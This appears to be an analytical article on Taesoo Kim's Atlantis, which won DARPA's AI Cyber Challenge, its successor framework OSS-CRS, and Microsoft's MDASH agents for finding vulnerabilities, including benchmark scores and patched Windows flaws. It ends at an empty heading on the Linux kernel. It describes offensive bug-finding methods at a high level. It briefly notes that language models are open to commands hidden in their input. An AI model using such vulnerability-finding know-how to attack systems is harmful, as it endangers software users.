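# Taesoo Kim on open-sourcing Atlantis and using AI bug-finders on real software

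## Atlantis in DARPA's contest, and DARPA's push to get it used

Atlantis is a computer system that searches the source code of other programs for security flaws, proves they are real and writes fixes, with no human help. Taesoo Kim, a professor and security researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), led Team Atlanta, which built it. In August 2025 Atlantis won the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a two-year contest that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran to learn whether AI could repair the open-source software that hospitals, utilities and banks depend on. First prize was $4 million.

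Kim was also a vice president of Samsung Research at the time (Georgia Tech, 2025). Team Atlanta's members came from six institutions: Georgia Tech and its research institute, two Samsung research laboratories, and the South Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH. Several had won hacking contests such as DEF CON CTF and Pwn2Own, and they entered DARPA's contest with hackers' tools and doubts about AI.

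### What the contest asked for

A program that does this whole job alone is called a cyber reasoning system (CRS). The flaws it looks for are often errors in handling input. For example, a program that opens image files might copy more bytes into memory than it has reserved, and an attacker could then craft a file that crashes the program or takes control of it. To score on such a flaw, a system normally first produced a proof of vulnerability, an input that makes the program crash or misbehave. It then wrote a patch, a change to the source code that had to remove the flaw without breaking the program's normal functions.

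The organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source projects written in C and Java. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the final that Kim co-wrote, sets out the rules. Some challenges covered a project's entire code, while in others the system received a recent change and had to find what the change had broken. A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points, a patch up to 6, and a verdict on another tool's warning up to 1. Correctly grouping all three earned up to 7 more, but a wrong grouping lost points. Late submissions earned as little as half their value. A team that was right half the time lost only 6% of its score on a challenge. The seven finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models.

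Kim thinks outsiders misjudge which part of finding bugs is hard. On *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), the podcast of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), Kim said that a tool can point to suspect places in source code without much difficulty, but that building an input that triggers the flaw is harder. The input has to pass every check between the program's entry point and the suspect line, then put the program into the exact state in which the error occurs. Kim insists on such an input because developers ignore security tools that raise many false alarms and keep using those that show them an actual crash.

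### How Atlantis works

Atlantis rests on three techniques that are much older than language models:

- Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see which ones break it.
- Symbolic execution treats the input as a set of unknowns. It records, instruction by instruction, the conditions under which the program takes each branch, and a solver then computes an input that meets them.
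- Static analysis examines code without running it, for instance to map which functions call which.

All three have problems on large projects. Randomly altering a file seldom produces a valid one when the format is strict. Symbolic execution accumulates more conditions than a solver can handle. Kim said that even the map of function calls is extremely hard to build for something the size of Linux.

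Team Atlanta used language models to get past those sticking points. A model reads the code, works out what format the program expects and gives the fuzzer a dictionary of useful words. One of Kim's examples is the symbolic execution of Nginx, a widely used web server. In places, Nginx compares two strings by their hashes, short values that a function computes from each string, rather than letter by letter. A hash function is practically impossible to run backwards, so the solver cannot work out which input would give the required value, and the analysis stops. A language model can recognise from the code that the function is a hash. Atlantis can then replace it with an identity function, which returns its input unchanged, so that the solver only has to handle an ordinary comparison. The replacement is sound where both strings go through the same function, since equal strings have equal hashes.

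*ATLANTIS*, the team's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), describes a manager program that builds each project's code, divides the budget and starts several modules. One module searches for flaws in C, one in Java, and a third, Atlantis-Multilang, in both. The C module runs three fuzzing engines side by side and passes promising inputs between them, because each engine does well on different programs. The Java module starts from calls that an attacker could exploit and looks for inputs that reach them. When a module produces a crash, the manager reruns it to confirm it, discards duplicates and sends the rest for patching.

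Eight patching agents then try to write a patch. An agent is a program in which a language model calls tools and acts on the results over many steps. Atlantis takes the first patch that passes validation, which means the program builds, the proof of vulnerability no longer works, and the project's own tests still pass. A patch can pass all three checks and still be wrong.

Atlantis-Multilang, the module that relied most on language models, produced 84 of the 118 proofs of vulnerability that passed the contest's checks, about 71%. That share is an imperfect measure of the modules' relative productivity because the surviving logs are incomplete, and Multilang ran on every project while the C and Java modules each ran on only some.

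### From scepticism to reliance

Kim told OpenSSF that early in the contest the team tested every language model service it could find on its own benchmark and judged them all unusable. The team's motto became "don't touch those areas", and it relied on traditional tools in the August 2024 semifinal. With those tools, it was one of seven teams to advance, each of which received $2 million from DARPA (2024).

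Around the semifinal, the team repeated its tests. One of them replaced names in the source code with meaningless words, so that a model could not guess what a function did from its name. Earlier models could not follow the logic of the renamed code at all, but newer ones could, even in code that the team had written for the test and that no model could have seen in training. After that, Kim said, the team put an enormous effort into agents and also gave some of its older analysis to language models.

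Kim gave no scores for these tests, so his account rests on memory. Zhang and colleagues provide firmer evidence. In the lab, they ran ordinary parallel fuzzing on the flaws planted for the final, and it found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The contest systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzing missed, 14 of them in Java. Zhang and colleagues give language models most of the credit, partly because one finalist had added almost nothing else to plain fuzzing and still found several of the 22. That inference is reasonable, though the contest logs seldom show which technique found which flaw.

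Kim still did not favor relying on language models alone. In the same interview, he said that they are slow and expensive, and that because their input and output are plain text, they are open to attacks that hide commands in ordinary input. In The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition at DEF CON* (2025), he said that "giving up on traditional tools is not the way to go."

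### The results of the final

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the official results for all seven teams together. The semifinal figures come from slides that Andrew Carney, who managed the contest for DARPA, showed at the award ceremony (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*).

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
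| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

The finalists patched 43 of the 63 planted flaws, or 68%. DARPA mistakenly wrote in one place that they patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified", but they identified 54, so that share is 80%. DARPA's correction at the foot of the same page gives the 68% correctly as a share of the planted flaws. The correction also explains why older accounts give 77% found and 61% patched. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later reduced the total to 63.

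Better models explain only part of the large jump from the semifinal. Carney recalled in another episode of OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that the semifinalists had worked with a few hundred dollars of computing. The finalists had $135,000 each.

DARPA's figure of about $152 per task is, according to Carney's slides, the cost per successful submission of any kind, whether a proof, a patch, a verdict or a grouping. It is also easy to misread as the cost of repairing a flaw. The seven teams spent about $359,000 in all, or roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched, though the teams were often paying to solve the same problem. That may still compare well with the cost of human labour.

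Because the challenges used real software, the systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws, 12 in Java and six in C, and 11 patches. CyberScoop noted that all 11 patches were for Java. Later counts are higher. Zhang and colleagues list 25 real flaws and 12 patches. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, reports that the security firm Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues from the contest before anyone told the maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project and decide which fixes enter its official code. Not all 27 were security problems. The maintainers of Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, warn users to expect any kind of exception when the library processes a document, so an exception there does not count as a flaw. A crash is better evidence of a flaw than a pointer to suspect code, but the maintainers may still have nothing to fix.

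Atlantis finished with 392.76 points. Trail of Bits, a New York security firm, came second with 219.35, and Theori, a US and South Korean company, came third with 210.68. Zhang and colleagues, whose group includes members of the winning team, attribute the margin mainly to stability, so the victory is evidence of good engineering at least as much as of better flaw-finding. Atlantis built most of its lead in the later phases, after the second- and third-place systems had stopped working. It failed some challenges, including all those based on Apache POI, but it kept running. Around half of the planted flaws could be found with a single basic technique, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied such techniques reliably would have placed in the top three.

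In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode about the final, Kim said the team found a serious one-line error in its own system six hours before the submission deadline and was up at five in the morning fixing it.

### DARPA's plan for getting the systems used

DARPA had planned from the start for what researchers call transition to practice, the move from a research result to regular use by the organisations that need it. Kathleen Fisher of DARPA explained in the same episode that the agency first required all seven finalists to publish their systems as open source to collect their prizes. Four, including Team Atlanta, did so on the day of the announcement, and all seven systems were public by late September 2025. AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* holds their code, along with the contest's own infrastructure and challenges. Atlantis was still not easy to use, because the contest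 version was built for a large cloud cluster that few outsiders could afford.

The second measure was a further $1.4 million in prizes for integrating the technology into software that matters to critical infrastructure. Each finalist could earn up to $200,000, in steps of $10,000. Accounts differed on what would qualify. Sabin (2025), in *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*, a newsletter from the news site Axios, reported that teams would have to show that infrastructure organisations were using the tools. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, spoke more loosely of teams going out into critical-infrastructure software and rolling out solutions.

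Hospitals were a particular focus. ARPA-H, the US government's research agency for health, joined the contest in March 2024 and committed $20 million to its prizes and to putting the results into use, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. It wanted the integration prizes to reach hospital systems too. It argued that a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment, can force a hospital to send patients elsewhere or even to close. Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H added in DARPA's podcast that a hospital has many types of device, all of which must work around the clock, and that off-the-shelf security tools were not adequate.

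DARPA also invited anyone who maintains or develops infrastructure software to write to it for help with integration. Sabin reported that by the day of the award, the organisers had been meeting regularly with more than 40 government agencies.

The integration prizes ended in March 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 commercial and open-source projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, and that DARPA had paid out $830,000 of the $1.4 million. That is exactly $10,000 per flaw. The outlet also said that a team could earn at most $10,000 per project, which is hard to reconcile with that figure unless several teams were paid for the same projects. The flaws Team Atlanta found included some in U-Boot, which starts up many embedded devices, and in several core Apache libraries.

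So the money went largely to repairs in widely used code, and there is much less evidence that infrastructure operators are running the systems themselves. Cybersecurity Dive called efforts to get operators to adopt them "nascent". Tyler Nighswander of Theori said the company had signed agreements with fewer than five critical-infrastructure organisations. Some organisations did not see how the technology would work in their environment, some thought their own security staff sufficient, and others were interested but could not get permission. Carney answered that equipment makers build on open-source packages, so a repair to a package benefits even a vendor that never replies to DARPA. That is true, but a repaired package protects a hospital only once the vendor ships the update and the hospital installs it.

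Trail of Bits has had the clearest success in health care. It has worked with the US Department of Health and Human Services to find flaws in medical devices and has got many of them fixed. It had to build a new system for this, because every system in the contest worked from source code and the software in medical devices usually comes only as machine code.

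## Publishing Atlantis and making it run outside the contest

Kim described the team's plans for Atlantis in the podcast episode that OpenSSF published in February 2026. The episode was evidently recorded earlier, because Kim said that a technical report of more than 150 pages would come out "around next week", and that report appeared in September 2025.

Kim did not think publishing the contest code, as DARPA required, would be enough to make Atlantis useful, because even Kim's laboratory lacked the cloud resources to run it. The laboratory was making a version that could run on a local machine without the contest's dependencies. Kim and other teams were also defining a common interface so that anyone could run any team's system in the same way. They would publish a draft for comment, then the local version about a month later, under a permissive licence that allowed companies to use it.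 The goal was to make these systems part of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service that continuously fuzzes more than 1,000 open-source projects.

Kim had commercial plans too. Hospitals and government bodies wanted to analyse their software, but they often had no source code and had to work offline. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, was helping prepare a version that customers could start with one click. Four of Kim's PhD students had formed a company to audit smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money automatically.

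Kim said Samsung had started running the open-source release on its own projects immediately after the contest and was already benefiting. Kim was also a Samsung executive at the time, so he was in a position to know but had an interest in saying so. He did not say how many projects Samsung had run it on or how many flaws it had found.

### Why the published code was hard to use

Team Atlanta's *Research & Code* page links to the semifinal and final versions of Atlantis, but few outsiders could do much with them. In Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community* (2026), Andrew Chin, the PhD student who leads the follow-up project in Kim's laboratory, blamed incompatible infrastructure and a lack of long-term maintenance. The other finalists' code had similar trouble. In his May 2026 slides, *OSS-CRS*, Chin marked only two of the seven systems as active, with two archived and three showing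 no activity.

The follow-up project is OSS-CRS, a framework for running cyber reasoning systems on an ordinary machine. In *OSS-CRS*, the March 2026 paper that introduced the framework, Chin, Kim and colleagues examined the code of all seven finalists and identified three barriers to reuse.

The first is duplicated infrastructure. Five of the seven teams reached language models through the same software, LiteLLM, but every team wrote its own code on top to track spending, enforce limits and choose between models. Each also built its own environment for testing patches. When a model provider changes its interface, every team has to make much the same fix.

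The second is that the published systems still depend on the contest's cloud setup, which ran on Microsoft's Azure and no longer exists. Atlantis needs more than 20 virtual machines and 42 TiB of storage (about 46 terabytes). It also calls Azure's own software to add and remove machines while it runs, so a user cannot simply rent the same number of machines from another company.

The third barrier is monolithic design, which makes it hard to take one part out of a system and use it elsewhere. If Atlantis had the better fuzzer and Buttercup, Trail of Bits' system, had the better patcher, a researcher who wanted both would have to rewrite one of them inside the other system. For the same reason, researchers can't tell from the contest scores which techniques work best.

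The March OSS-CRS paper overstates the second barrier. Its abstract calls all seven systems "largely unusable outside their original teams", but its comparison lists standalone versions for three of them and a guide to running a fourth locally. Atlantis was among the three that had neither. Trail of Bits released a laptop version of Buttercup along with its contest code in August 2025. According to Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!*, this version needs 8 processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk space, and the user can cap what it spends on language models. So the runner-up had a usable product about seven months before the OSS-CRS paper appeared. In the paper's August 2026 conference version, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote "the majority" instead of "all seven".

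### How OSS-CRS works

OSS-CRS does not look for flaws itself. It supplies the machinery that every team had built separately, and the cyber reasoning systems plug into it. The person running it provides a software project and one configuration file, which says which systems to use and what each may consume. Three commands follow:

1. *Prepare* builds the containers for each system. A container is a package that holds a program together with everything it needs to run, walled off from the rest of the machine. At this stage the containers hold only analysis tools, so they can serve for many projects.
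2. *Build* compiles the project under test, adding whatever each system needs, such as code that reports memory errors or records which lines have run.
3. *Run* starts all the chosen systems together. They work until they reach a time limit or someone stops them.

The project has to be in the format that OSS-Fuzz uses, with a description of the environment in which it compiles, a build script and at least one harness (a small program that passes test inputs to the project's functions). Kim's team chose this format because so many projects already have it. By default the systems search the whole project, but a developer can also give them a recent change to concentrate on, as in some of the contest's challenges.

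Each system gets its own processor cores, a fixed memory limit and a dollar budget for language models. All model requests go through a single gateway, which gives each system a separate key, tracks its spending and blocks further requests once its budget is used up. Without a cap, a single system can spend more than $1,000 an hour on models. The gateway also lets the user switch models without changing a system's code, including to models on the user's own servers.

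The systems exchange fuzzing inputs, proofs of vulnerability, patches and warnings about suspect code only through a shared folder, and each selects which files to use. One team's fuzzer can therefore find a crash that another team's agent repairs, and if one system fails, the others can keep working with what it has already shared. The framework names each file after a hash of its contents, so identical files appear only once, but this does not catch different inputs that trigger the same flaw. Chin and colleagues suggested grouping crashes by the chain of function calls that led to them, but in March that was still a possible extension.

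### What the port kept and left out

The team first tried to put each contest system, with all its containers, inside one large outer container. That made it hard to limit resources or find errors, so they instead turned Atlantis's three flaw-finding modules into separate systems that users can run independently.

Adapting Atlantis-Multilang to run outside the contest took about three person-days, the C module more than four, and the Java module about one. Most of the changes were to configuration, how each module compiled a project, and how it submitted its results. But the people who made them knew Atlantis well, and Chin and colleagues warn that a system tied more closely to the contest would take longer to adapt.

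They kept the main fuzzers, the language-model agents and the analysis code. They removed the C module's backup fuzzing engines and the scheduler that divided its time among harnesses. Without the backup engines, the module may miss some flaws, since each engine does well on different programs. They also removed concolic execution, a form of symbolic execution that follows the program as it runs on a real input, from Multilang and the Java module. It had caused compatibility problems on many projects and had contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the contest, although Kim had said in the podcast that the rescue of symbolic execution by language models was "a pretty amazing outcome of the competition".

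Atlantis's eight patching agents were not among the three modules. The only patching system on the March paper's list of integrated systems is a new one named after Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Adding it took about one person-day, and it can rebuild the project and retest each patch through the framework. Confusingly, the same paper credits Atlantis with the patches in its trial.

### The trial on eight projects

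To test whether the ported Atlantis still worked, Chin and colleagues ran it on eight OSS-Fuzz projects, including databases, parsers, network servers and cryptographic libraries. The smallest had about 3,000 lines of code and the largest nearly two million. Some had only recently joined OSS-Fuzz, while others had been heavily fuzzed for years. Atlantis ran on each project for up to 24 hours, using 16 processor cores and 64 GB of memory on a single machine, and each campaign had a $50 budget for language models.

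The team reported 10 previously unknown bugs, including three of high severity. Most of the 10 were memory errors in C. When the paper came out, maintainers had fixed three bugs, confirmed another, and not yet responded to the other six.

With one campaign per project, the model fees came to at most 8 × $50 = $400, or $40 per bug. Counting only the four bugs that maintainers had accepted by then, the fees were at most $100 per bug. These figures exclude the machine and the labour of checking and reporting the bugs, and the labour could easily cost more than the models. Still, the contest had given each finalist $50,000 of model credit, while these campaigns found bugs on a budget that a small open-source project could afford.

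The August version of the paper gives lower figures of seven previously unknown bugs, one of high severity, in six projects. Its abstract does not explain the change. Maintainers may have rejected or downgraded some of the reports that were pending in March. If the seven bugs came from the same eight campaigns, the upper limit on model fees rises to about $57 per bug. The August figures are better to cite because maintainers had five more months to respond.

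The trial shows that Atlantis can find real bugs without its cloud, and Chin and colleagues claim no more than that. It gives little evidence of how much the language models added, because they report no run of ordinary fuzzing on the same projects for comparison. They also had not measured whether several systems together find more bugs than one does alone, although combining systems is a main purpose of the framework. They list other limits. A project without a harness needs someone to write one first, which excludes a great deal of software. Atlantis was the only contest system they had ported by March, and language models give different results from one run to the next.

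### OSS-CRS under OpenSSF

In April 2026, OpenSSF announced that it had accepted OSS-CRS as a "sandbox" project, its entry level. The foundation provides mentoring, regular meetings and a home that does not belong to any one team. Jeff Diecks, who leads OpenSSF's work on the contest, explained in the announcement that the foundation also offers reviewers to check reports and patches before they reach maintainers. Some teams had already learned that maintainers dislike unannounced AI-written patches. Diecks said on OpenSSF's podcast that the group's advice was to open an issue first, explain how the system found the flaw and attach the patch for consideration.

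Diecks (2026) reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that Team Atlanta had by then used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP, the caching program memcached and U-Boot. Woeste adds that maintainers have fixed nine of these and confirmed eight more, for a total of 17, or 68%. FuzzingBrain, another finalist's system that OpenSSF now hosts, has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of those, a similar rate, and patched 36. Atlantis won the contest by a wide margin, but these totals don't show a similar lead on real software. They can't be used to rank the systems either, because they depend heavily on how long each team searched and which projects it chose. Some of Team Atlanta's 25 may also be among the 83 flaws that earned DARPA's integration prizes, since U-Boot appears in both accounts.

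The list of systems that run on the framework has grown quickly. By May 2026 OpenSSF listed Theori's RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain, a component from the finalist Lacrosse and at least seven from another finalist, Shellphish. It also listed patching systems based on commercial coding agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. Buttercup's patcher, which the March paper had used to illustrate the problem of monolithic design, was still only "planned" in OpenSSF's *CRS Registry*. By August, Chin and colleagues had reported porting components from every finalist. That removes the most obvious limit of the March paper, although porting a component is not the same as porting a whole system.

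In a May update, OpenSSF (2026) also announced three components for triage, the work of deciding which crashes are distinct and worth attention. One removes duplicate crashes using the method from ClusterFuzz, the software behind OSS-Fuzz. The update also included instructions for CRSBench, a benchmark for comparing systems under equal conditions. According to Chin's slides, its problems come from the contest and from Team Atlanta's internal tests. Researchers could finally use it to find out which techniques are responsible for the systems' results. However, the contest's problems have been public since 2025, so the training data for newer language models may include some of them.

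Experience with the framework also exposed a weakness in its basic design. OSS-CRS searches one project for any kind of flaw, while security researchers often look for one kind of flaw across many projects. OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) from July compare OSS-CRS with an AI agent that works as those researchers do, and note that OSS-CRS cannot carry knowledge from one project to the next, resume a campaign where it stopped or choose its own targets. The presenter proposed a richer format for passing on suspected flaws. It was still undecided whether OSS-CRS should also write the reports that go to maintainers.

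### OSS-Fuzz, hospitals and smart contracts

Kim has largely kept his promises about the software itself. The local version exists, the common interface works for other teams' systems, and OSS-CRS carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone, including companies, use and change the code. The one-click version for AWS is harder to find. In June 2026 the README of OpenSSF's *OSS-CRS* described local use, listed Azure as "coming soon", and did not mention AWS.

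The plan for OSS-Fuzz has not worked out as intended. OSS-CRS can run on OSS-Fuzz projects, but Google's service has not adopted the contest systems as its standard tools. When Google added automatic patching to OSS-Fuzz in July 2026, it used CodeMender, an agent from Google DeepMind. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes a process much like the one the contest required. OSS-Fuzz passes a confirmed crash to the agent, which looks for the cause, writes a patch and tests it. Google's engineers review each patch during the trial period, and the service sends none to projects that restrict AI-written code. Maintainers of C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz thus get patches without installing anything, so they have less reason to run OSS-CRS themselves.

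Kim described two pieces of work for hospitals and government bodies. One was a way to convert compiled programs into a form that the existing tools could analyse. The other was support for open-weight models, which an organisation can download and run without an internet connection. OSS-CRS provides a basis for using such models, because its gateway accepts models on the user's own servers. But it has no way to convert compiled programs and still needs a project that it can compile from source. Trail of Bits met the same obstacle with medical devices.

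Woosun Song, who worked on Atlantis as a graduate student at Georgia Tech, founded the smart-contract company, QED Audit. Tech Square ATL's *QED Audit’s DARPA AIxCC Winning Team is Proving Blockchain Can Be Trusted* names the Ethereum Foundation as a client and Kim as an adviser. QED lists other former members of Team Atlanta on its staff.

QED's most detailed public evidence is a May 2026 case study about Commonware, which develops blockchain software. In part of that software, a certificate carried two digital signatures. The first, V, approved a proposal, and the second, S, was the random value that chose the network's next leader. To save time, the software checked only that the sum V + S was valid. An attacker could therefore pick any amount Δ and submit V − Δ and S + Δ, since their sum is the same. By trying many values of Δ, the attacker could steer the choice of leader. QED's system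 found the error and wrote a working attack, and Commonware fixed it by giving each signature a random weight before adding them. *QED x Commonware* (O'Grady, 2026) reports that Commonware now uses the system to review proposed changes to its code.

That flaw is subtle, and a fuzzer that waits for crashes could easily miss it. But QED chose the examples and wrote the case study with its customer, and the case study gives no false-alarm rate. Kim's commercial argument was about time and money. He said that a smart-contract audit typically costs $20,000 to $50,000 and takes two weeks or more, and that AI could cut the time to between a few hours and a day. Readers can't use the case study to check this, because it doesn't give the price or duration of an audit.

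## Kim's move to Microsoft and the scans of Windows and Linux

While Kim's laboratory at Georgia Tech was turning Atlantis into OSS-CRS, Kim and several other members of Team Atlanta joined Microsoft and began work on a new system. Kim probably started there around January 2026. In the Microsoft interview *From research to reality*, Kim said the move was "about six months ago", and the interviewer mentioned that day's announcement of Project Perception, a set of Microsoft security agents, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 27 July. The March paper on OSS-CRS already lists Microsoft, which is consistent with a January start. Kim is still a professor at Georgia Tech, and is also a vice president at Microsoft, leading FORGE Labs (Frontier Offensive Research & Generative Exploitation), which aims to automate vulnerability research completely.

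Kim said the main reason for choosing Microsoft was its code. The company owns Windows, whose code few outsiders can read, and GitHub, one of the world's largest collections of source code. Kim also wanted Microsoft's engineers and computing power, and said that with them the team went from a design to a production-ready system in six months.

Kim says everything the team has done at Microsoft drew on the contest. Team Atlanta had used more than 100 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, on one OpenAI model alone. Kim learned that an agent told only to find bugs takes a long time, partly because it has to work out what counts as a bug. It does much better when asked to find something similar to a known flaw. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed*, the May 2026 post that announced the new system, stresses how much engineering it takes to make a language model audit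 code at a professional level.

### How MDASH works

Microsoft's Autonomous Code Security team, which includes several former members of Team Atlanta, built the new system, code-named MDASH (multi-model agentic scanning harness). Atlantis relied heavily on fuzzers, but MDASH starts by having language models read the code and suggest possible flaws, and tries to trigger them only in the last step.

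MDASH starts by indexing the code and studying past changes to work out where an attacker could get in. To help with this, it gives its agents access to the results of older analysis tools. Kim said that a language model has to read all the source code to map the calls between functions, which is extremely expensive, while traditional tools do it quickly and cheaply.

More than 100 specialised agents then scan the code, each for one type of flaw. Kim's team found that a single prompt covering every type distracts the model so much that it can miss the bug. The team builds the specialists from past vulnerabilities and their patches. When it learns of a kind of bug that the existing agents miss, it uses a research agent to create another specialist. A general agent also runs all the time and catches more than half of the bugs. Kim described these as relatively shallow, so the specialists matter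 mainly for the harder ones. He gave no figures on how serious the bugs found by the general agent and the specialists were.

Next, other agents debate each finding. Kim based this stage on experience with developers, who often respond to a report by saying that the program is behaving as documented, even if it crashed. One agent plays a defensive developer, and another plays an attacker who thinks the flaw is worth fixing. If they can't agree, MDASH marks the finding as less certain and spends more effort checking it later. The debate could filter out reports like those of the Apache POI crashes in the contest.

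After merging duplicate findings, MDASH tries to build a proof of vulnerability for each flaw, such as a PDF file that crashes a PDF viewer. Microsoft requires this proof only "where the bug class admits it". Some file types also need expert help. Microsoft wrote a plug-in that constructs valid files for the Windows logging system, because general-purpose models don't handle that format well enough.

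Kim named two kinds of flaw that are still hard for agents. One is side channels, in which a program leaks secrets through its timing or other performance characteristics. The other is code that departs from a formal specification, because the model has to compare very precise wording with messy code. In July, MDASH still needed source code, and Kim was working on support for compiled programs, such as many Windows device drivers. Hospitals had needed the same support from Atlantis.

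### What MDASH found in Windows

On 12 May 2026, Microsoft announced 16 Windows vulnerabilities that its engineers had found with MDASH. Four were critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on the machine remotely. Ten of the 16 were in the driver that handles TCP/IP, the basic protocols of the internet. An attacker could reach most of the 16 over a network without a password.

Four of the bugs were critical, and Rapid7 (2026), a security firm, urged anyone who runs a domain controller, the server that manages logins on a Windows network, to prioritize fixing one of them. Rapid7 counted 137 vulnerabilities in Microsoft's May patches. Microsoft presented all 16 of MDASH's bugs as part of that release, but its descriptions give April as the patch date for two of the critical ones. MDASH therefore accounted for at most 14 of the 137, or about 10%.

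One of the April flaws was in the service that negotiates keys for encrypted connections. The service copied a record that held the address of a block of memory, but not the block itself. Both records then held the same address, so the service released the block twice, an error that can let an attacker take over a program. The bug involved six source files. The best evidence for it was another place in the same code where the programmers had handled the copy correctly. Microsoft explains why "single-model systems missed this bug", but reports no test of such a system on this code.

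Microsoft's other Windows evidence comes from internal tests that outsiders can't repeat. In one, MDASH searched a sample driver that Microsoft uses to interview security researchers. It found all 21 planted flaws and raised no false alarms. Microsoft has never published the driver, so it is unlikely to be in the models' training data. But this was a single run on a small program with planted flaws, and the false-alarm rate on something the size of Windows could be very different.

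In the other tests, Microsoft ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components to see whether it would find flaws that the company had since confirmed. It found 96% of the 28 flaws in the logging driver, or 27, and all seven in the TCP/IP driver. Microsoft cautions that these results don't predict how many future flaws MDASH will find. The results also don't include the number of false alarms. The team built its specialised agents from past vulnerabilities, and Microsoft does not say whether it left these 35 out.

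The new flaws are therefore better evidence than the tests. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* later credited MDASH with finding ten more in a single month's patches. Seven of those flaws could allow remote code execution, and two of the seven had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Kim said that by July, Microsoft's developers could run MDASH on their laptops, and many teams scanned their code with it before a release. Unlike the contest teams, Microsoft owns the code it scans, so each finding goes to an engineer whose job is to fix it.

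### The CyberGym scores

Microsoft's main public test is CyberGym, a benchmark from researchers at UC Berkeley. It has 1,507 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. In each task, the system gets the unpatched code and a description of a known flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The test therefore measures how well a system reproduces flaws more than how well it discovers them. *CyberGym*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that the best systems at the time succeeded about 20% of the time.

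In May 2026, MDASH scored 88.45%, the highest score at the time. GeekWire reported 83.1% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 81.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, each working as a single model inside an agent framework. The companies ran the tests and reported the scores themselves.

Microsoft soon announced a score of 96.5%, but that figure uses a lenient measure. In August, Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, set out three ways to count success:

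| Measure | What counts as success | MDASH's score |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash | An input crashes the program through any flaw, even an unknown one | 96% |
| Target | At least one of the submitted inputs triggers the known flaw | 90.4% |
| Final submission | The one input that the system chooses triggers the known flaw | 86.3% |

CyberGym's public leaderboard uses the strictest measure, and MDASH scored 86.3% there in August, lower than its original 88.45%. The leaderboard introduced this measure only in July, so the lower score doesn't mean that MDASH had got worse. The different measures do make Microsoft's lead hard to judge. A chart in the same post compares MDASH's any-crash score of about 96% with scores between 83.2% and 85.6% for four rivals. If the rivals' scores are for final submissions, MDASH's real lead over the best of them was less than one percentage point.

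The benchmark is also becoming less useful as scores rise. In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst urges the industry to move on from this version of the test. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* reported in June 2026 that Berkeley researchers had developed a successor, CyberGym-E2E, which also evaluates patches.

MDASH missed 52 tasks in the any-crash test. In eight, it never identified the intended flaw, and in ten, it found the flaw but its validation stage wrongly rejected it. In the other 34 (65%), it could not build a working input. This supports Kim's view from the contest that triggering a flaw is harder than pointing to it. Microsoft plans to improve this stage by connecting MDASH to fuzzing services such as OSS-Fuzz, which would make it more like Atlantis.

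### Does the system matter more than the model?

Kim argues that MDASH's strength comes from the system around the models. Georgia Tech's *Taesoo Kim in Tech Times* quotes Kim as saying, "The model is one input. The system is the product." MDASH can use an expensive model for hard reasoning, a cheaper one for routine debates and a third for an independent opinion. When a better model appears, Microsoft can add it without rebuilding the rest of the system.

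The CyberGym results give this argument some support. In May, MDASH used only generally available models and beat Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. Microsoft then improved the system without changing the models, and its score reached 96.5%. Microsoft had not said which measure it used for the May score, so some of the rise may come from a change in how it was measured. A later version gave up to 90% of the work to MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a small security model that Microsoft had trained with help from Kim's team, and the rest to GPT-5.4. Suleyman and Gallot report that this version scored almost as well at half the cost.

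But better models have also raised the scores greatly. When CyberGym came out in June 2025, the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 17.9%. Ten months later, Mythos Preview scored 83.1%. depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* describes raising the success rate from about 28% to 53% by designing a better system. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 50% and nearly erased that advantage.

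Microsoft's own experiments support this. When it tried newer models on the 52 failed tasks, they solved between 19 and 23. In one task, the older models had found a real flaw but described it so vaguely that the validation stage rejected it. GPT-5.5 identified the exact line that released the memory too early, so the later stages could check the finding.

A good system can therefore beat a stronger model for a while and reduce costs, but the next model may catch up within months. Kim's claim that the system lasts longer than any one model is more convincing than his claim that it matters more than the model. Testing the second claim would require Microsoft to publish scores for the same models with and without MDASH.

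### The Linux kernel and Rust

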